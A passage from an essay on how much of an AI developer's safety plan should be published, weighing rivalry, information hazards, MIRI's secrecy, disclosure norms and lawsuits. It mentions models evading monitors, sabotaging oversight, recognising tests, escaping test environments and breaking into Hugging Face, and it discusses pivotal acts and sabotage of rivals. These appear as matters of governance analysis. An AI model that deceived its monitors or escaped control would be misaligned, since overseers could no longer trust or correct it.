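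Bucknall and colleagues think each developer must keep its specific protections confidential. But even rival countries could agree on standards for protecting weights, and on ways for inspectors to verify the protections without access to the weights. Countries already do something similar in cryptography, where they share standards and keep their own implementations secure.

Securing a model's weights matters far more than keeping the plan secret. A state that stole the weights could run the model, remove its safeguards and use it to help build the next one, and it would gain little more from reading the plan.

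### When the developer would stop

A rival can learn from published stopping conditions how the developer will behave, even though they reveal no technology. Karnofsky claims that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Karnofsky expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, energise its competitors, and probably help them raise money and hire. Karnofsky also rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both stopped, but each gains by carrying on. A competitor that welcomes the other side's pause may have no interest in a deal for both to stop.

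A rival that knew the conditions in advance could reserve computing power for the months when the leader was likely to stop, court the leader's customers, and offer jobs to researchers who would soon have less work. It might also influence whether the conditions applied. One of Anthropic's two commitments to delay holds only while the company believes it has a clear lead, so a competitor could end the delay by catching up or appearing to catch up.

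But Karnofsky's claim is mainly an argument against pausing. A competitor that sees a pause as an opportunity will exploit it whether or not the conditions were published in advance, and publication only gives it time to prepare. Karnofsky gave a different reason for not committing to conditions for a unilateral pause, which is that they are very hard to specify well when so much depends on politics and on which evidence will persuade people. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances that might call for such a pause, and may adapt it for publication.

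Some stopping conditions work only if rivals know about them. A developer that would stop if two competitors did the same has to tell them, or they can't accept the offer. Bostrom expected openness about goals and governance to build trust and reduce the pressure to cut corners, especially if competitors believed they would share in the winner's success. Karnofsky observes that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw. The case for secrecy is therefore weakest for conditions that depend on what others do. It is a little stronger for conditions the developer would act on alone, but even then the developer could name the danger that would make it stop and keep private its forecast of when that would happen.

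### How long a secret would last

A rival that copies a safeguard can make the world safer. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that both countries gained from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. They see a similar opportunity in safety frameworks, which mostly contain what all parties already know. They consider joint work on testing and research infrastructure riskier, partly because tests for weapons-related abilities can expose national security information.

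Secrets also leak. Bostrom noted that staff and interns take ideas with them when they change employers. A plan is particularly hard to contain because the people who carry it out have to know it. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". It suggests that this probably helps companies near one another but not developers in China. Espionage can still carry secrets there. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies, and a company could likewise hide its plan from the public but not from foreign spies.

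Technical leads are short in any case. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. Casper and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says the gap has historically been 6 to 18 months. All these estimates compare released models, so they leave out any extra lead a company has from models it hasn't released.

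A short lead supports arguments both for and against publishing. Rivals have been catching up within months even though the leading companies hide their methods, so published plans can't be the main way they catch up, and most technical secrets in a plan would soon be out of date. But a developer that is four months ahead would lose half its lead if a disclosure saved its rival two months. The six months of control work in Bostrom's example are longer than Epoch AI's average gap. If the private lead is no longer than that gap, even perfect secrecy about the plan would not give the developer enough time for the work. It would also need its rivals to slow down, and it could hardly negotiate that without telling them much of its plan.

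## Information that is dangerous in anyone's hands

Even a developer with no competitors would have reason to keep parts of its safety plan from the public, because some facts help anyone who wants to hurt people. The field's term for this, "information hazard," comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

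### How true information does harm

Bostrom's catalogue has about thirty entries, from nuclear blueprints to spoiled film endings. Four of them bear on safety plans:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop without the details. Before 1945, the thought of using nuclear fission in a bomb was an idea of this kind. Proof that something can be done may also be enough to set others to work.
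- An attention hazard comes from pointing at facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and doesn't know which would work best, so a document that narrows the search helps even if it contains nothing new.
- A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field, which gives many people new abilities, some of them harmful, whether or not anyone has a particular enemy in mind.

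Bostrom also counts the loss of intellectual property as an information hazard, because a firm is harmed when a competitor obtains its secrets. When judging safety plans, it is better to treat trade secrets separately from weapon designs, because a leaked weapon design can kill strangers rather than only cost its owner money. The people at risk would probably agree to keep the weapon design secret, but they have no such interest in protecting a company's lead.

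Some information is both commercially valuable and dangerous in anyone's hands. A new training technique might be worth a lot of money to its owner and also bring everyone closer to AI that nobody can control. A company that withholds it has a strong incentive to cite the danger and not mention the money. Anthropic does at least treat commercial value and danger as separate grounds for redaction, so a reader can ask which one applies.

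### Threat models, weak safeguards and powerful ideas

A threat model describes who might attack, what they would need and how they would go about it. Developers need one to decide which safeguards to build. Bostrom points out that the better defenders get at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

A developer can publish much of a threat model without publishing the attack. In its policy, Anthropic describes one group it worries about as a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Such a team lacks the help of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The policy describes the scale of harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Legislators can use this information, but attackers learn very little from it. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific routes to weapons that could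 cause such harm and share them with policymakers.

The same distinction applies to cyberattacks. Defenders learned from OpenAI's announcement of Astra's hacking abilities that they should hurry to secure their systems. A list of the vulnerable systems and their flaws would have been much more useful to attackers.

Weak safeguards are harder to write about, because an honest plan has to disclose them. A working jailbreak is a data hazard, and a remark that a company's filters perform worse on one subject than on others is an attention hazard, since it shows attackers where to focus. But a company could report how many hours skilled testers needed to get past its filters, which would show readers how strong the protection was without showing them how to defeat it. Anthropic already acknowledges publicly that it can't guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers".

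Some researchers also worry that published accounts of how developers test AI systems may end up in the training data of future systems, which could help those systems recognise when they are being tested.

Ideas that could speed up dangerous capabilities are the hardest to judge, because their effects may not show for years. A company can't tell whether a page of new theory is dangerous by reading it, as it usually can with a page about weapons.

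### MIRI's closed research

Four years before it challenged AI companies to publish their plans, the nonprofit MIRI stopped publishing most of its own research. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in *2018 Update*. Most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to the question of how openly to discuss potentially dangerous work. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers publicly online.

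MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would make AI systems easier to understand and direct, and Soares thought these could be of two kinds. They might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks rounding errors. It makes results more trustworthy but never makes a computer faster, so MIRI would want everyone to have concepts like that. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't identify photographs of cats by itself but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Spreading concepts of that kind might bring dangerous AI closer. Because nobody could tell in advance which kind an insight would be, Soares argued for delaying publication, potentially for a very long time.

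Only two of the five reasons in Soares's summary concern danger. The others are that MIRI was in a hurry, that half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and that researchers work faster when they don't have to explain themselves. Even the argument from danger was partly about productivity. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them explore an idea with colleagues before deciding whether it was safe to publish.

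Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get scientific feedback, help researchers elsewhere and raise money from donors who couldn't see the work. But on balance he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

Secrecy inside an organisation can also keep colleagues from helping each other. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a disputed account of the period before the formal 2018 policy, a former researcher recalls that around 2017 staff were told not to ask what others were working on. They were supposed to take their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. The 2018 policy was meant to let insiders talk more freely, so it may have worked quite differently in practice.

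Two years after the announcement, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had been too slow, which was part of the reason for giving up and an uncomfortable result for a policy meant to speed research up. But this doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. Soares didn't list secrecy as a possible cause, MIRI kept the policy, and nobody can say how an open version of the project would have gone.

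*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, because of MIRI's secrecy, nobody outside really knows what it tried in some research areas, what failed, or why. With a short explanation, another team might have rescued a good idea that MIRI had carried out badly, or avoided spending two years on a wrong theory. MIRI may still have had a reason to keep quiet, since an idea that fails as a route to safe AI can help somebody build unsafe AI, but outsiders can't check whether that was the case.

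Outsiders also couldn't tell how much of MIRI's secrecy was due to danger. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader who believed that MIRI withheld most of its work as hazardous asked for at least the cost, hours and general type of each secret project. A MIRI employee replied that research had been closed by default for fear of speeding up AI, but that MIRI didn't publish full lists of its outputs and budgets because it preferred to stay flexible and seek donors who would accept that. The employee also said that, in their personal view, a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, even though it produced essentially nothing.

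MIRI has since focused more on reaching the public. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* puts policy work and communication ahead of research because MIRI thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI had no product to sell, so commercial motives don't complicate its case as they would a company's. Its worry about dangerous ideas was reasonable when it adopted its nondisclosure policy. But its experience also shows how easily such a worry gets mixed up with convenience, and how hard it is for outsiders to tell which one explains an organization's silence.

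### When secrecy protects users of software

Computer security researchers have argued about this for decades, over flaws that are certainly dangerous. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can publish it at once, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell only the vendor, who may then do nothing. Most researchers now use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately, give the vendor time to fix it, and then publish.

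Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. In July 2025, it began a trial of naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

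Secrecy protects users here because somebody is using the time to repair the flaw. The grace period protects them less than it used to, because AI can now turn published fixes into attacks, as it did with Firefox. Vendors therefore have a reason to deliver fixes faster, and perhaps to describe them less fully at first, but this doesn't justify secrecy for a vendor that has no fix on the way.

A dispute over car keys shows what can happen when a company controls when flaws in its product are published. In 2013, Volkswagen persuaded the High Court in London to stop three academics from publishing a paper on weaknesses in an anti-theft chip that many car makers used. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. Fixing the cars already on the road would have meant replacing keys and electronics, and the injunction did nothing to make that happen. Meanwhile, car owners had less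 reason to consider buying a steering lock. If the removed sentence held the most dangerous detail, cutting it in 2013 would have protected drivers about as well as delaying the whole paper for two years.

A safety plan can contain several kinds of weakness, and they resemble a software flaw to different degrees.

| Weakness | Who could fix it | What secrecy does |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | The vendor, usually within months | Protects users until they have the fix |
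| A working jailbreak | The AI developer | Protects the public until the developer blocks it |
| A new route to a biological weapon | Governments and medical researchers, perhaps over many years | Protects the public for as long as there is no defence |
| No reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its supervisors | Nobody yet | Mostly delays the search for a solution |

Jailbreaks can be handled much like software flaws, and developers who pay outsiders to report them already practise a form of coordinated disclosure. The case for secrecy is much stronger for biological threats than for any software flaw, because people can't install an update against a disease. Forcing publication of a biological threat after 90 days would be reckless. The people who could build defences still need to know about it, so it makes sense for Anthropic to share information about specific threats with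 policymakers.

The last row of the table is the most important for a plan that runs through to superintelligence. The news that a company can't yet tell whether its models are honest is of little use to a terrorist, but very useful to other researchers and to a government deciding whether the company should continue. Admitting this would embarrass the company and might reassure a rival somewhat, but those harms are separate from the risk of misuse. An exact account of how a model evades its monitors would be more sensitive, because someone could use it to train a model to do the same. The company could leave out that account and still admit the problem.

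Coordinated disclosure works for software because an outsider usually finds the flaw and can set a deadline. With a safety plan, the developer finds the weakness, judges how dangerous it would be to reveal, and decides when to reveal it. Outsiders don't know the weakness exists, so they can't set a deadline, which weakens the developer's case for withholding it.

### How much of a plan is hazardous

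Most of what the public needs from a plan would be of no use to an attacker. This includes a company's goals, the names of the people who can stop a training run, the share of its staff who work on safety, and a promise to stop if AI systems begin to sabotage their own oversight.

A safety plan can occasionally reveal dangerous information. A stopping condition that names one biological technique to test for could reveal which technique experts fear. A budget could do the same if it listed a large sum next to a single obscure threat. In both cases, the company can describe the item more broadly, for instance as serious help with biological weapons, and share the exact details only with people who need them.

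MIRI itself kept to roughly this division. It withheld the technical content of its research but published its reasons for secrecy, the broad themes of the work and its annual spending, which it expected to be slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. It also announced that its main project had failed. The AI company Conjecture went further in one respect by publishing its internal rules for withholding hazardous research, partly so that others could hold it to them. In their 2022 challenge, Bensinger and Yudkowsky asked only for plans with the "sensitive parts fuzzed out". So people who worry a great deal about dangerous ideas saw no conflict between that worry and a public plan.

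A harder case is a plan whose central step is a dangerous idea, such as a new way of building AI that would be easier to control and also much more powerful. The company couldn't explain why it expected the step to work, but it could still state what the step has to achieve, what evidence would show that it had failed, and what the company would do in that case. Readers would know that the plan had a gap and how much depended on the missing part.

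Redaction can itself create a hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a British intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Redacting text under a heading that names a particular weapon might have a similar effect. Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists but expects to explain it often in only very general terms, which avoids most of this problem but tells honest readers less.

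Another question is who decides what is hazardous. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz as observing that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status from access to secrets, and so tend to see publication as a threat. Outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay private. An AI company's staff have this bias towards secrecy and also a financial interest. They may still be right about a given passage, but someone without their interests would have to read it to find out. Anthropic's rules for outside review do not allow the company to hide a passage from its reviewers merely because it is sensitive or might leak.

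## How published risk statements are used in lawsuits

A company's lawyers may object to publishing a passage even if no terrorist or rival could use it. If a developer writes that its models might cause a catastrophe and a model later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can read that sentence to a jury. Plaintiffs in the United States have begun quoting AI companies' own words against them. How much a quotation helps depends on what the plaintiff is trying to prove.

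### Knowledge of the danger

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes a kind of harm it could have foreseen. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove what a company foresaw, and a published warning can provide much of the evidence they need.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 over harm it blames on ChatGPT, including a shooting at Florida State University in which two people died. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe input. Florida infers that OpenAI has "known for years" that its product advises people on dangerous acts.

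Florida also quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that superhuman AI could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, but this is much weaker evidence. The harm a company foresaw has to resemble the harm that happened, and someone who fears a superintelligence hasn't necessarily foreseen that a chatbot will help a gunman. By the same reasoning, an estimate of catastrophic risk in a safety plan would matter most in a suit over a catastrophe.

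Florida also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn. Manufacturers must warn of dangers they know about or ought to know about, unless the danger is obvious. The technical report was a public warning, but a warning has to reach the people at risk in a form they will notice, and few parents read technical reports. A company that publishes a danger only where specialists will look can therefore create evidence that it knew of the danger without meeting its duty to warn, and the remedy is to tell users more.

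Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman contains ten claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal children's privacy law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). By 10 September, a federal judge had sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

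### Conduct that departs from a policy

Consumer protection laws forbid companies from misleading customers about things that affect their decisions. A developer can break these laws by ignoring a policy it published voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal version, has brought cases since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Newer statutes on frontier AI carry separate penalties.

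Florida measures OpenAI against the company's own Preparedness Framework. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, although the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. Florida also cites OpenAI's pledge to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Because the pledge included a figure, Florida can compare it with the 1 to 2 per cent that the team received, according to press accounts in the complaint.

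The same pledge appears in a federal suit by Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt's 2025 account of the case, lists claims of product liability, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. Hunt asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company restored the pledge and followed its 2023 post, "Planning for AGI and Beyond". OpenAI responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

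Hunt's request shows how a published plan could become a court order. But the 2023 post consists mostly of principles, such as introducing powerful systems gradually and seeking outside review, and a judge would have trouble deciding whether a company had complied with them. A plan with steps and conditions would be much easier to enforce, so a company that fears such an order has a reason to stay vague.

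OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Florida cites it to argue that OpenAI's nonprofit parent sets the rules for ChatGPT and so belongs in the case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In an amended complaint in October 2025, his parents compared successive versions of OpenAI's published rules and alleged that the company had weakened its instructions on self-harm shortly before launching GPT-4o. A public history of revisions therefore helps plaintiffs as well as reviewers who want to hold a company to its word.

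On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Publishing more about risk would address at least the accusation of inadequate disclosure.

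The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on the same day. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The agency can use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation also extends to METR, the nonprofit that tests models, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, so giving a document to an outside evaluator may not keep it from investigators.

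Courts usually dismiss vague boasts, such as a claim that safety is core to a company's mission, as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on, but they take specific promises more seriously. A developer can still be specific and lower its risk if it separates what it does now from what it intends to do, and says promptly when either changes. It can also point out that few people chose a product like ChatGPT because of its safety framework, which most never read, though a government or a bank might well have read it before buying.

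### Orders to stop development

A claim for damages generally requires that somebody has already suffered harm. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety, and a court can order whoever is causing it to stop.

Four nonprofits relied partly on this theory when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to bar further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier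 AI Development* (2026), they cite remarks by Amodei, Elon Musk and other company leaders that AI could destroy civilisation, and incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites.

In California, the outcome of a public nuisance case can depend on what a company knew. In 2017, a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A chief executive's public warnings about AI could help prove that a company knew of its dangers. Courts in other states have been more sceptical of nuisance claims over products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, rejected one over opioids in 2021.

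In September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion relies on several incidents OpenAI had itself acknowledged, including its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Florida also used what OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed, citing a news report that the two companies faced tens of thousands of incidents when the public knew of only dozens. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

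The motion was still pending in mid-November. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had paused training of its most capable models until it added safeguards. A published plan could support the same kind of defence, because a developer that had announced its stopping conditions and could show that it had obeyed them would have a better answer to Florida than one that had kept them private. The eight states are also asking for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No company could meet that demand without explaining its methods to a court.

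### What investors need to know

Securities law pushes companies to disclose more, because investors who lose money on a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement was false on an important point or left one out. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its initial public offering warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing for its own offering (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Fear of being sued led Anthropic to produce one of the longest lists of dangers that any AI company has published, because investors would struggle to claim that a company hid a risk it had described to them.

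Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If that is right, a more alarming safety plan could create a problem because investors would compare the two documents. A company can avoid this problem by making them consistent.

Since 1995, a safe harbour in American law has shielded companies from investors' suits over forecasts and plans that they label as forward-looking and accompany with meaningful warnings. It would do little to protect a safety plan, because it doesn't apply to initial public offerings or to claims by users, states or accident victims. It also doesn't cover statements about the present, so it wouldn't protect a company that wrote "our monitoring catches sabotage" if the monitoring didn't work.

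### Agreeing in public to slow down

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow their development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs rely largely on public statements, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026).

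The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, so a developer that publishes the conditions under which it would stop alone runs little antitrust risk. An offer to stop if competitors do the same is riskier, but it is the part of a plan that competitors most need to read. A private offer wouldn't be safer, because courts can find an agreement in private messages too, and secrecy tends to make an agreement look worse.

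AI companies may not be able to defend an agreement that restricts competition by arguing that it makes people safer. In 1978, an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court held that a group can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Courts are more likely to allow shared testing standards, since they weigh the benefits of such standards against their effect on competition.

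In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting. Antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together, so a developer could present its plan for a joint slowdown as a request for legislation or a waiver. The staff who signed the July statement did something similar by calling on the government to support a global effort.

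### What a number does to a negligence case

The fear of liability is greatest when a plan contains numbers. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A precaution is required if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

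Suppose a developer publishes an estimate that its models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the developer skipped a $4-million-a-year safeguard and the catastrophe happened, the developer's own estimate would make the omission look negligent.

But this calculation assumes that the safeguard would have removed all of the risk. Removing half would have been worth $5 million a year, still more than the safeguard's $4 million cost. If it would have removed less than 40 per cent, it would have been worth less than it cost, and the developer had a sound reason to skip it. A developer is therefore in a stronger position if it publishes the estimate together with the costs and expected effects of the safeguards it rejected. If it publishes only the estimate, a plaintiff can present the part of the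 calculation that hurts the developer and leave out the rest.

The company's position changes if it keeps the estimate to itself or never makes one.

| The company's estimate | What the plaintiff can use | How the company might defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The figure of 1 in 10,000, before the suit even begins | It warned the public and can explain why it rejected the safeguard |
| Kept in internal files | The same figure, once the company has to hand over its files | It can still explain the decision, but must also explain why it hid the figure |
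| Never made | An expert's estimate, made after the event | Nobody could have known the probability |

If the company never made an estimate, its own expert might persuade the jury that the risk was only 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would then be $1 million a year, and the $4 million safeguard would look unnecessary. Negligence law is meant to prevent this by holding a company to what a reasonable developer would have known, so a company can be negligent for failing to investigate. That rule works well for familiar dangers, such as a barge coming loose, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to work out what a reasonable developer would have estimated.

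Jurors may also hold a risk analysis against the company that did it. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had or hadn't weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. He reported that they tended to punish companies for having done the analysis. A developer worried about this might tell its staff never to write down a probability, and would then understand its own risks less well.

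Negligence law is meant to hold a company liable for a disaster it could have prevented for $4 million, so the public isn't harmed by that verdict. The harm comes when fear of the verdict stops the company from estimating the risk. Damages also matter less as the catastrophe gets larger, because plaintiffs can't collect more than the company has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would cover the loss in this example but not one several times larger.

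### What silence protects

A lawsuit can bring a company's private files into court, which is an obvious objection to lawyers' advice to stay silent. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a process known as discovery. A company that destroys documents when it expects a suit risks penalties from the court.

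Florida's complaint shows how much private material can become public. It quotes Greg Brockman's personal diary, which became evidence at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. It also uses memos about Altman's honesty that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to the board, and an email in which Jan Leike, who led the superintelligence team, told the board that the company was putting products and revenue first. OpenAI published none of this material, which is far more damaging than the sentence from the technical report.

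A company's attempt to avoid scrutiny can become part of a lawsuit against it. In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of people on its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company did not disclose the flaw until the *Wall Street Journal* learned of the memo. Investors then sued because Google's filings had described such problems as mere possibilities. Its parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

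Silence gives a company some protection. A private plaintiff usually has to persuade a judge that the complaint is plausible before getting much access to the company's files, and a published admission can decide whether the judge is persuaded. Many cases also settle before the files become public. But attorneys general and the FTC can demand documents before they sue anyone, so silence protects a company less against governments than against people like Hunt, who have little evidence beyond what the company publishes.

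A company can also try to keep its assessments from plaintiffs through attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. Privilege wouldn't cover a safety plan that engineers use to run the company, even if they sent a copy to a lawyer. It also doesn't cover facts, so a company could withhold its lawyer's memo about a failed safety test but would still have to disclose that the test had failed.

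Some companies strengthen their claim to privilege by having a law firm commission the assessment. This can make the assessment less useful, because the company usually loses the privilege if it shares the document with outsiders. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how lawyers handling data breaches discouraged investigators from writing down their findings or recommendations. An AI company that treated its risk assessments this way would find it harder to learn from them, and outside reviewers might never see them.

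### Protecting candid assessments

Legislators and courts have dealt with this problem in other fields by limiting how plaintiffs can use certain evidence. American courts don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies won't hesitate to make them. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of suits for damages, but plaintiffs can use the facts its investigators gathered. A 2005 law protects reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations from discovery, but it doesn't protect patients' ordinary medical records.

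Companies have also asked judges to recognise a general privilege for self-critical analysis, mostly without success. In 1992, a federal appeals court refused to apply one to a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have many other incentives to carry them out. Frequent small accidents give a cruise line such an incentive, but the argument is weaker for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a company can go years without estimating its probability and suffer no visible consequence.

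In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would have given AI developers immunity from some suits over mistakes made when professionals, such as doctors, used their products. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish documents describing its model and the model's intended behaviour. It could have redacted trade secrets, but not information about safety.

A narrower law could bar plaintiffs from using a developer's published probability of catastrophe to prove negligence, but still let them use test results, incident records, budgets and the decision to skip a safeguard. In the example above, the jury wouldn't hear the figure of 1 in 10,000, but it would hear that the company had turned down a $4 million safeguard and why. If the law protected published estimates but not those in internal files, hiding an estimate would expose a company to more legal risk than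 publishing it.

Such a law would deny victims evidence that might have won their case, and a developer might publish a careless estimate because nobody could hold it against the company. Legislators could reduce the second problem by protecting only estimates made in good faith and explained well enough for others to check. They would also have to leave companies liable for lying. Otherwise, a developer whose own staff believed the risk was 1 in 100 could publish 1 in 10,000 and use the law to deceive the people it was meant to inform.

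## Plans that would be politically damaging to state

A law that kept published estimates away from juries would do nothing about voters, customers or foreign governments, who can turn against a company without suing it. Some plans might lose a developer its political support on the day it published them. At least five strategies could have this effect:

| Strategy | What it means | Who would object |
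|---|---|---|
| Using a decisive strategic advantage | Gaining a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else, then dictating terms | Foreign governments, and anyone who distrusts whoever holds the lead |
| A pivotal act | One actor takes a step, probably using its own AI, that prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI | Other developers, and governments that reserve the use of force for themselves |
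| Sabotage of rivals | Damaging competitors' data, chips or training runs to delay them | The targets and the countries they operate in |
| Handing decisions to AI | Letting AI systems make choices that officials, managers or voters make now | Much of the public |
| Pausing alone | Stopping while competitors continue | Investors, customers, and officials who want their country to stay ahead |

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean power so great that even rivals with nuclear weapons could not put up significant resistance.

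A company may fear that people would misunderstand such a plan, or understand it and object. A better explanation can fix a misunderstanding, but if people would object to a plan they understood, hiding it takes away their chance to stop it.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act rests partly on the premise that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading (*AGI Ruin*, 2022). A careful developer that builds AGI first therefore has only a short time before a careless one catches up, and must use its AI to stop the others.

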